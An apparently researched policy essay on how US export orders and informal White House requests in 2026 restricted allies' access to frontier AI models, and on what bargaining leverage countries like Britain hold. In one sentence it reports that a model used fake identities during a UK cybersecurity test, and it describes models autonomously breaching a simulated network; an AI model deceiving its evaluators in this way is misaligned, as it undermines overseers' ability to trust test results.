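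The department's legal authority is disputed. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, export specialists told Reuters that the department might not be able to lawfully restrict a hosted model, because customers use it remotely and nothing physically leaves the country. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the order ended before the question was settled.

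The European Union had the clearest loss. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that Washington's order ended the offer within days.

The Telegraph reported that Downing Street spent the weekend after the order pressing the White House for an exemption, and that a source close to President Trump put the chance at zero. The British government reportedly denied having asked. No exemption followed. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence, because armed forces now use the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model when "a foreign government" switched it off.

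The government eased the controls for US institutions first. On 26 June it sent Anthropic a letter allowing the company to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 of them, including large companies and government agencies. Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported this in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

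Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. When the controls ended after 18 days, Anthropic restored the model only to the approved American organisations. It wrote that it was coordinating with the government to extend access to other partners, including international ones, but gave no date. A foreign bank or agency that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in its systems still could not use it at that point.

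### Requests, partner lists and an unpublished framework

While the order was in force, the White House found that it could restrict a model without issuing another order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman the day before and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

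Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed and began a limited release the next day. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The government's reason was that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. Foreign customers again had to wait, and this time there was no order to challenge.

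The request also had little basis in the government's published policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The order called the process voluntary and ruled out turning it into a "licensing regime". *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, its executives told reporters that the voluntary framework did not yet exist.

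In July the government went further. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of organisations that receive their most powerful cybersecurity models. Until then the companies had chosen these organisations themselves, Anthropic for Project Glasswing and OpenAI for its equivalent programme, Daybreak. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearing house for software vulnerabilities found with AI.

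The White House disputed this, with an official saying that it does not approve AI releases and that taking part is voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official as saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with the letter of 26 June, in which the government did what CNBC described and approved specific institutions for a specific model. The controls were still in force then, so the letter doesn't prove that approval remained compulsory after they ended. But a company that had just lost its best product for 18 days had good reason to treat approval as compulsory.

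If CNBC's sources are right, the companies can no longer promise an ally a place in these programmes. Australia's electronic intelligence agency negotiated its use of Mythos before the change. A similar agency applying in August would have needed the company's agreement and probably the White House's.

Allies can't easily find out what the White House would want from them. In early August officials presented the completed testing framework to selected companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the officials did not intend to publish it. The framework was expected to govern which "trusted partners" could use an advanced model early, but it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The British government did not answer Axios' questions about this, and the EU declined to comment. The June executive order also classifies the tests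 of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The review applies only to closed models, which customers can use but not download, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). It leaves out open models like those Meta and Nvidia are developing. Washington is therefore most likely to delay the release of the models that allies most want from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had warned in July that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States "bogged" itself down while Chinese models caught up.

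### The AI Security Institute loses its early access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American vetting organisations received it and that the company had never before bypassed AISI in this way. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to "domestic and international partners", almost the same words it had used about Mythos 5 two months earlier.

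Anthropic did not explain why it had left AISI out. In July the institute had reported that Mythos 5 used fake identities during a cybersecurity test. That might have been a motive, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company had not connected the two. OpenAI still let AISI test its Astra model in the same week, even though it rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "critical". When asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

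On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), officials reasoned that the United States should secure its own systems before its partners received the models. A senior official added that this was appropriate "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model.

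It is unclear whether Anthropic acted before the White House asked. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, but nobody has published the date of the request. Politico took the company's handling of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that it had agreed. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. If so, the request dates from the beginning of September or before. Anthropic may instead have been following the July arrangement, under which it would have needed approval to give any Mythos model to a foreign body. Its announcement is consistent with both explanations, and in both the company was deferring to Washington.

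The official's claim that this had always been the policy is doubtful. AISI worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch and tested Astra in September. The claim could still be true if American agencies had finished with both models first, but a special request would hardly have been necessary if the policy had already been settled.

Less is known about what OpenAI did. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get to test the new models from either company, and describes this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI declined to comment. It had given AISI its most capable model earlier in the month, so its position on Sol and Luna can't be inferred from Anthropic's.

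Britain's public reaction was muted. An unnamed official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg on 25 September, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met President Trump at the United Nations three days earlier.

Around the end of September, the heads of AI companies reportedly signed an agreement with Trump in Washington. Butcher gives its name as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and describes it as self-regulation. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The companies were therefore taking on new commitments to Washington in the same weeks that AISI was shut out.

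The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says American developers could again give the British government early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented. The Telegraph also listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google did hold models back in September, it did so despite having promised "priority technical access".

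### Orders, requests and federal contracts

These events involved different kinds of pressure, and a junior partner can protect itself against some of them better than others.

| Method | Example in 2026 | What a company risks by refusing | Would a binding contract with the ally help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Fines or prosecution under export law | Very little, since standard contracts excuse a company that obeys the law |
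| Request without legal force | GPT-5.6, June; AISI, reported in September | A formal order, or less cooperation from officials later | Yes, because the company would have a legal reason to say no |
| Pressure through federal contracts | Anthropic's "supply chain risk" label, early 2026 | Loss of business with US agencies | Partly, if breaking the contract cost more than the lost business |

The government had used federal contracts against Anthropic before any of the models in this dispute existed. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, effectively blacklisting it. No American company had received that label before, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in July. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government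 uses their technology.

This dispute was about the US government's own use of AI, and none of the reports on the AISI request mention contracts. It still gives companies some idea of how much a quarrel with the administration can hurt them. OpenAI and Google also sell to the US government, and they could reasonably decide that early access for a British institute is not worth a similar fight.

The threat has limits, because the government wants the models and can't easily cut off a supplier it depends on altogether. By May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and use Anthropic's new models. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, use Mythos in operations against adversaries.

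Washington also has testing agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the programme in May, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which had taken part since 2024, had updated their MOUs. The American agreements are therefore of the same general type as Britain's, but the US government gets more out of them because it can also issue orders and cancel contracts.

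The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the American tests. If AISI has to wait for the American review, its access depends partly on how quickly the centre works and who directs it. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about the centre's independence. The arrangement would also make it easier for the White House to prolong a review for political reasons, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

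### What compliance with a request reveals

Anthropic's compliance in June is weak evidence of how much its MOU with Britain is worth. The company was under a legal order to suspend access, and it would have had to obey even if it had signed a binding contract with the British government, however much it cared about its promises to allies.

In September no law prevented Anthropic from giving a model to AISI, so it was choosing between an informal request from one government and a non-binding agreement with another. It seems to have followed the request. This case is better evidence of how much an MOU is worth when keeping it is inconvenient.

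Anthropic could do this without contradicting anything it had signed. Its MOU commits it to continue research with AISI, but not to give the institute every new model before release. An Anthropic executive who wanted to refuse the White House could have cited a history of cooperation and a general statement of goodwill, but no obligation.

A contract might have changed the outcome. Suppose Anthropic had agreed to give AISI each new model 14 days before release and to pay compensation if it missed that deadline. When the White House called, the company could have answered that complying would put it in breach unless the government issued a formal order. Officials would then have had to decide whether delaying a close ally's safety tests justified an order whose legal basis export specialists already doubted.

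Officials might have issued a formal order anyway, as they did in June. But that order also cut off American customers, drew a public protest from the cybersecurity industry and came up at the G7 summit. A request takes officials almost no effort, and the public may never hear of it. A contract that made Washington use a formal order would at least make interfering politically harder. For the same reason, the contract should not let the company suspend access just because a government has asked it to. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend service over a security risk, and the White House could easily describe its request as a response to such a risk.

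Fear of Washington may explain Anthropic's choice better than indifference to Britain. Washington had lifted the June order less than three months earlier, and the company needed the government's goodwill to supply Mythos to anyone. The evidence also comes mainly from one company. OpenAI let AISI test Astra around the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, so companies may differ in how far they will go for an ally, or Washington may press some harder than others.

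### Why the restrictions ended

The Commerce Department lifted its order after 18 days, and the reported reversal on AISI came 17 days after the first report of the request. A junior partner might treat such decisions as manageable interruptions if companies, their customers or allied governments can reliably get them overturned within three weeks.

The interruptions lasted longer than those figures suggest. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so it waited nearly six weeks for the reversal. Even a short delay can defeat the purpose of testing, because a tester's warning may come only after the model is on sale. When the June order ended, foreign partners still had no date for getting Mythos 5 back.

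In June, the company's own efforts probably mattered most. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and met Commerce Department officials and the National Cyber Director on 15 June. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, computing capacity for the testers' research, and prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

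Officials gave a similar explanation. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also links the decision to the company's security commitments. Soon after the order, Sacks had said that the problem should be easy to solve and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

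This supports the view that an AI company can persuade the US government to change a decision, but Anthropic was negotiating for its own product. It made concessions to the government, and foreign customers benefited because the company wanted to sell to them again. They also got a slightly worse product, since the new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests. Companies may have more influence before a rule takes effect. The June executive order reportedly began with a 90-day testing period, which lobbying helped reduce to 30 days.

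The evidence that customers ended the June order is weaker. The cybersecurity experts who signed the open letter, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, argued that the order took good tools away from defenders. Officials may have listened, but Lutnick credited the order's end to the work with Anthropic. The government did release Mythos 5 to American institutions first, which suggests that it cared more about domestic users than foreign ones.

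Allied governments had even less visible effect in June. At the G7 summit, Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" of depending on one provider. Britain did not get an exemption, if it asked for one. People familiar with the administration's thinking expected Trump to lift the restriction for everyone rather than exempt a particular country, and that is what happened with Fable 5.

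That counts somewhat against Leicht's view that officials readily grant allies narrow exemptions when someone has a reason to ask. The order did not test his proposal, because in June no American company had a data centre abroad whose profits depended on an exemption. But it gives no reason to think an exemption would have been easy to get.

The best evidence of allied influence comes from October. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. If so, a British minister persuaded the White House to withdraw a request it had made less than two months earlier. This is plausible because Britain was asking only for a testing institute to see models early, a modest request compared with the exception to a national security order it would have been asking for in June.

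But the story rests on one newspaper's account, and British officials had an interest in claiming credit. The White House had asked the companies to wait only until American agencies finished testing, so the delay might have ended without lobbying. By October the White House had its new accord with the companies and a rule on reporting incidents, so it may have felt less need to control who else saw the models.

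There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI pressed for AISI's return. They had less reason to than Anthropic had in June, when it was trying to recover a product used by hundreds of millions of people. AISI has some value to them, and Anthropic cited the institute's work when it defended Fable 5's safeguards on 12 June. But a company may prefer to save its influence for disputes that affect its revenue.

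The October reversal reportedly allowed the companies to share new models with AISI but did not require them to. Nothing reported about it prevents the White House from making the same request again.

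## What a junior partner can offer or withhold

How much a junior partner can get from an AI company depends largely on how well each of them would manage without a deal. Economists call this the outside option, and it sets the least that either side will accept. A country that already has a good model from a rival company can turn down poor terms, and so can a company that has another place to build its data centre.

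### How two sides divide the gains

A common rule in bargaining theory gives each side the value of its outside option plus half the surplus, the extra value the deal creates. Suppose a country wants guaranteed access to a frontier model, and the company that owns the model wants a site for a data centre. Access is worth 10 to the country and the site is worth 6 to the company, so the deal produces 16 in total. Without a deal, the country would use a slightly weaker model worth 8, and the company would build on another site worth 5.

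The surplus is 16 − 13 = 3, and each side gets 1.5 of it. The country ends with 9.5 and the company with 6.5. The country pays the company 0.5 to reach that division, perhaps by charging it less for electricity.

If the country's alternative is a much worse model, worth only 2, the surplus rises to 9. The country then ends up with 6.5 and the company with 9.5. The model and the site are as valuable as before, but the country pays 3 more because its alternative is worse.

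The two values for the country's outside option reflect the disagreement about how much the best models matter. People who think a slightly older model is good enough for most work would put the value near 8. If Leicht is right that entire industries could fall behind with slightly worse models, it is closer to 2.

If the outside option is 8 again and Washington cuts off access with probability p, leaving the country with nothing, access is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average and the surplus falls to 3 − 10p.

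| Situation | Country's outside option | Company's outside option | Surplus | Country ends with | Company ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alternative model | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Poor alternative model | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Good alternative, 10% risk of a cut-off | 8 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Good alternative, 30% risk of a cut-off | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

If the risk that Washington overrides the agreement is 30%, signing produces no gain to share, and above that the country is better off keeping the weaker model. A country whose alternative is worth only 2 would gain from signing at any risk below 90%. Countries with poor alternatives may therefore sign agreements that Washington is quite likely to override.

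The risk also costs the company money. At 10%, the company ends with 6 instead of 6.5, so it has a reason to seek assurances from Washington before signing. But if the risk appears after the two sides have fixed the price, the country bears the whole loss unless the contract provides for a refund.

Losing everything is also an extreme assumption. The June order lasted 18 days, about 5% of a year. If the harm were proportional to the length of the interruption, the country would lose 0.5 and the deal would still be worth signing. If the country could switch to a backup model worth 6 after a cut-off, the deal would leave a surplus as long as the risk of a cut-off stayed below 75%.

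*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) disputes the rule behind these numbers. It argues that an alternative affects the final deal only if a bargainer would do better by leaving. If neither side earned anything during the talks, the country and the company would split the 16 evenly. The country would get 8 whether its alternative was worth 8 or 2, and only an alternative worth more than 8 would improve its terms. In the experiment, this prediction performed well against the conventional one.

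The conventional rule works better when each side keeps receiving its 8 or 5 while they negotiate, because that income lets it wait. A health service that already runs a rival's model keeps benefiting from it during the talks. A ministry that has only asked a rival for a quotation gets no such benefit, and the company may reasonably doubt that it would leave. A government would therefore be in a stronger position if it started using a second supplier before negotiating with the one it prefers.

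### Electricity and data-centre sites

An asset gives a government bargaining power only if the company would struggle to replace it and the government can decide whether the company gets it. Governments have a lot of control over sites, because ministers can speed up planning permission, influence who gets a grid connection and designate areas for data centres, as Britain has done with its AI Growth Zones.

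They do less well on replacement, because companies can choose among the many countries that want data centres, and a slow country starts behind. A British project takes ten months longer than an American one. If delay costs as much in Britain as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate it does in the United States, those ten months cost a 100-megawatt site about $460 million over its life. They also estimate that doubling the electricity price would add $441 million, which implies that the original electricity bill is about $441 million. On these figures, even free electricity in Britain would not quite make up for the delay.

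The valuable thing to offer is therefore a site that already has permission and a grid connection. A government that prepares several such sites before it has a customer takes a financial risk, but it can then offer a company months of extra operation, which few other hosts could match.

Norway's experience shows that a valuable site does not automatically bring access to models. When OpenAI did not take the capacity near Narvik, Microsoft rented it. The owners had an excellent alternative to OpenAI, but they were selling computing capacity for money, not for access to models. To secure that access, the Norwegian government would have needed to make it a condition of the project before the owners signed with anyone.

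### Chip-making equipment and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need to move data quickly. The third, Micron, is American. No AI company could replace these suppliers within a few years.

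*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes ASML's machines as a possible weapon for denying a country advanced chips. The Dutch government licenses their export, but the machines contain American technology, including light sources made in San Diego, and the United States claims control over some foreign products that depend on its technology. It could also retaliate against ASML directly. South Korea could restrict memory exports by law, but this would damage one of its most important industries.

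The threat would also take time to work. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have, although they would eventually need ASML's parts and engineers. AI companies buy processors, not lithography machines, so they would notice the restriction only once processors became scarcer. That shortage would hurt every AI company, including any that had kept its promises. The threat is therefore more useful against Washington than against OpenAI or Anthropic alone.

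Carrying out the threat can also weaken it. Liu gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Copying ASML's machines would be much harder, but a long restriction on exporting them would give the United States a strong reason to try.

Forethought suggests that allies might eventually demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the data centres if the United States withdrew access to AI. This would preserve the allies' leverage after they had delivered the chips, but it is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to it. Forethought places the idea in a much later period, when governments fully understand what very advanced AI means for their security.

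### Customers

American AI companies have many foreign users. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). Use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in America. Losing its users abroad would badly hurt a company like this.

Losing one country would matter much less. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. A government contract worth $100 million a year would equal about eleven hours of revenue at that rate. The figure for consumer use is also a poor guide to revenue, because some consumers pay nothing and businesses can spend far more than individuals.

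When computing capacity is scarce, an AI company can more easily replace a lost customer, because it can sell the same capacity to someone on its waiting list. A country's purchases therefore give it the most bargaining power when the company has spare chips.

A government controls only part of this demand, because it can choose what ministries, schools and hospitals buy but not what private firms buy. It could ban a company from the national market, but its citizens would then lose access to the model, which is the harm it was trying to avoid. A narrower threat, such as excluding the company from new public contracts, is more believable because a rival could do the work.

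### Skilled staff

AI companies open offices abroad partly to hire researchers they can't persuade to move. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and in 2025 Anthropic planned to triple its international workforce. Anthropic also planned to expand its applied AI team fivefold, mainly to serve foreign demand, so the location of some of these jobs depends more on where customers are than on where researchers live.

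The staff are hard to replace, but the government does not control them. It can fund universities, issue visas and make a city attractive, but it can't easily stop an engineer from resigning and moving to California. A reader of Forethought's proposal suggested that Britain could take over Google DeepMind, which is still registered there. Britain would get an office and employment contracts, but the researchers could leave, and Google would still control the computers they need.

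A government can pay to keep some of this expertise at home. Liu cites Britain's Sovereign AI unit, which operates like a venture capital firm and has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind. The investment may strengthen British industry, but a stake in Isomorphic gives ministers no say over who can use DeepMind's Gemini models.

### Testing skill

Britain's most distinctive asset is AISI, whose staff work for the government. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems since it was founded in 2023. Its test of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, is the best evidence of what a company gains from AISI's expertise.

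AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and tested whether a model could break into it without human help. AISI's earlier tests each included a weak path planted for the model to find. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of those tests, a 32-step attack, and that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

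GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.

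OpenAI gained independent support for a difficult judgment about its own product. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general instruction. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out this level. Judging this properly required a well-defended target, and AISI had spent five months making one. AISI concluded that its results supported the "Critical" rating for both models.

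OpenAI could have bought some of this elsewhere. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a private security firm. Another firm, Irregular, also tested GPT-6 Astra, using real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63% on easy ones, up from 14%. Neither model solved a challenge in the most difficult category. A company that only wanted to know whether Astra was more dangerous than its predecessor could have learned that from Irregular.

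The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's electronic intelligence agency, is harder to replace. It reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and it knows from its own work how real attackers behave. Other governments may also trust a government institute's findings more than those of a firm hired by the AI company, although the American testing centre can offer OpenAI something similar.

Britain has full control over AISI and can usefully offer its testing to companies, but threatening to stop that testing would be a poor tactic because Britain would lose a lot by doing so. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. If AISI refused to test a model in protest at a company's behaviour, British organisations would miss the next warning.

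Britain could ask for more in return. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before its launch, which left OpenAI little time to make changes. AISI could reserve its newest tests for companies that promise it more time before release. It would have to keep investing in new tests, because the models solved its Zero Energy test the first time AISI used it, although its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last "a lot longer".

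### The obsolescing bargain

A host country's bargaining power can grow after a company invests. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, so governments offer it generous terms. Once it has dug a mine, it can't move the mine elsewhere. The government can then raise taxes, demand a larger share or seize the mine, especially if local firms have learned to run it.

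The same thing can happen in the example of the site and the model. Once the company has built its data centre, leaving might be worth only 1 to it instead of 5. If the two sides renegotiate, the surplus is 7, and the country ends with 11.5 and the company with 4.5. But the company could have had 5 by building elsewhere, so if it expects a renegotiation, it will not come without legal protection.

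Vernon's theory fits the nationalisations of the early 1970s quite well, though even then some companies protected themselves. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes two American copper companies that Chile nationalised in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

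The theory fits manufacturing less well, particularly high technology. Kobrin, cited by Eden and colleagues, found that host governments usually did not gain power over manufacturers over time. The companies' knowledge was hard to copy, and they kept the host dependent by steadily supplying new technology. In Mexico, the government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered, when they still wanted access to the market. The carmakers gained power once local suppliers and dealers relied on them.

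A data centre is like a mine in that its building and power connection can't be moved. It is also like a high-technology factory, because the company can move the model and controls it, the customer accounts and new versions from abroad. A government that seizes a copper mine can sell the copper, but one that seizes a data centre can't make the company supply its next model, and the processors it keeps lose value as newer ones appear.

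Those processors could still run an open-weight model, which improves the host's position somewhat, provided it has the engineers and spare parts to keep the data centre working. A host should therefore prefer a data centre that can run other companies' models.

The host may become dependent as well. Suppose that after several years its hospitals and ministries rely on the company's model so heavily that its outside option falls from 8 to 4, while the company's has fallen from 5 to 1. The surplus is then 11, and the country ends with 9.5 and the company with 6.5, the same as before construction. Forethought's advice to adopt AI widely can therefore backfire if the country relies on a single company's model.

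Who owns a data centre matters as much as where it is. In Norway, OpenAI planned only to rent capacity, so cutting the electricity would mainly have hurt the site's owners, Nscale and Aker. Leicht's compute-for-access deal can work as he intends only if the AI company has invested enough of its own money in the data centre that an idle site would hurt it.

Washington might also side with the company. Eden and colleagues describe how foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program in the 1980s by getting the US government's support, moving drilling rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments. Leicht expects the AI company to lobby Washington for its host, but it could also lobby against the host if the two had a dispute.

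The history favours asking for guarantees early, before the government grants permission or a grid connection. The government can also keep its bargaining power by approving a large project in stages and checking, before it issues each new permit, whether the company has delivered the promised models. Once the company stops expanding, it has less reason to cooperate.

### Rival suppliers

A second interested company can improve a country's terms, but only if it is a serious rival. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, by Abreu and Manea, studies a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. The standard prediction is that the seller gets either half of the most the keener buyer would pay or all of the most the other would pay, whichever is higher. If a site is worth 6 to OpenAI and 5 to Anthropic, the host can expect 5. If it is worth only 2 to Anthropic, the host can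 expect 3, the same as if Anthropic were not interested.

This prediction applies only to patient bargainers who behave in a particularly simple way. Abreu and Manea find that, under looser assumptions, the price in this example could be anywhere from 3 to 6, and the parties may waste time before agreeing. The government could reduce the uncertainty by auctioning the site and stating in advance what access to models it wants.

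Companies that have already invested may not welcome newcomers. Eden and Molot, in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, argue that a second wave of foreign companies adds a third side to the negotiation between a host country and an investor. An AI company with a data centre in Britain might, for example, oppose giving a rival cheaper electricity. The government should therefore avoid promising the first company exclusive treatment.

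If several companies sell similar models, they will compete on price. Forethought hopes that most of the economic gains will then go to the factories, experts and businesses that use AI, many of them outside the United States. Britain's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep this competition open, though none of the agreements guarantees a price.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that a large, determined customer can change AI suppliers in months. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the two fell out, according to Fortune (2026). Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, dated the break to about three months earlier. However, the department was in a public quarrel with Anthropic and wanted to look independent, and a hospital trust would have far fewer engineers.

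A second American supplier offers limited protection against Washington, because it helps more in a dispute with one company than under a general policy. The June order covered only Anthropic, so a British firm with an OpenAI account could have carried on working. In September, however, the White House made the same request of OpenAI and Anthropic, so an institute that had relied on one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

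Open-weight models protect against both, but they lag behind the leading American models. The gap was about eight months for the DeepSeek model of April 2026 and is probably smaller for more recent Chinese models. A gap of several months hardly matters for summarising documents or answering routine questions from the public. It can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break into the network, while its successor succeeded every time.

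The gap also varies by task, since Kimi K2.7 could write the exploit code that had worried Washington about Fable 5. A government should test open-weight models on its own work instead of relying on a general ranking. It also needs processors to run the models and developers who keep publishing new ones. A Chinese developer could keep its next model private, and the downloaded version would fall further behind every month.

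### Bargaining jointly

Countries that want AI investment often weaken each other's bargaining position. Eden and colleagues describe "locational tournaments", in which local governments compete for an investor by offering better incentives. An AI company can make countries compete in the same way, for example by using an offer from Norway to get cheaper electricity from Britain.

Suppose several possible host countries agree not to undercut each other, which lowers the company's outside option from 5 to 2. The surplus becomes 6, and the country ends with 11 instead of 9.5. The company gets 5, which is more than its outside option, so it would accept if it had no better site. But the agreement would have to cover most of the attractive sites. If the United States and the Emirates stayed out, the company could build there and the agreement would achieve little. Each member would also be tempted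 to offer the company a private discount.

Liu favours small coalitions of countries with complementary strengths. One example is the supply of optical components for AI chips, where France's Soitec, Israel's Tower Semiconductor, America's Lumentum and Sweden's Sivers Semiconductors each specialise in a different part. Such a group could build things that no member could build alone, and Liu expects the mutual dependence to discourage coercion. But Lumentum would be subject to US government orders, and the example does not show how the other members would agree to cut off a buyer.

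Britain made two agreements with other junior partners in autumn 2026. The first, with Canada, came on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph reported that AISI would regain its early access. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments to sharing more information on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, including sensitive material through Five Eyes channels. They will also work on common security standards and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

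Coordinated evaluations could give the two countries some power over companies. If AISI tested cybersecurity and its Canadian counterpart tested something else, a company could get a wider examination by admitting both. If a company admitted only one of them, the other might still learn about the risks from its partner, as far as confidentiality rules allowed. The announcement does not include a common demand for access, and the two governments did not agree to negotiate with companies together.

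Kanishka Narayan and Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Oslo on 12 November. It covers more of the assets a company might want. The two governments agree to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, including the secure commercial hosting of public computing work. They also plan closer links between their defence AI bodies, and between AISI and AI Norway on testing.

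Norway has plentiful hydroelectric power, and Britain has a larger market and more experience of testing models. Together they could offer a company a site, customers and testing of its models, and ask for access in both countries in return. British public services could also run open-weight models on computers in Norway, which would give Britain a better alternative to a deal without needing any company's consent.

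So far this is only a possibility, because the statement creates no rights or obligations and the ministers committed only to explore its projects. Britain's agreements with Norway and Canada do not oblige either country to respond if a company withdraws a model from Britain, so the company could still settle with each government separately.

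## Whether a promise from Washington would hold better

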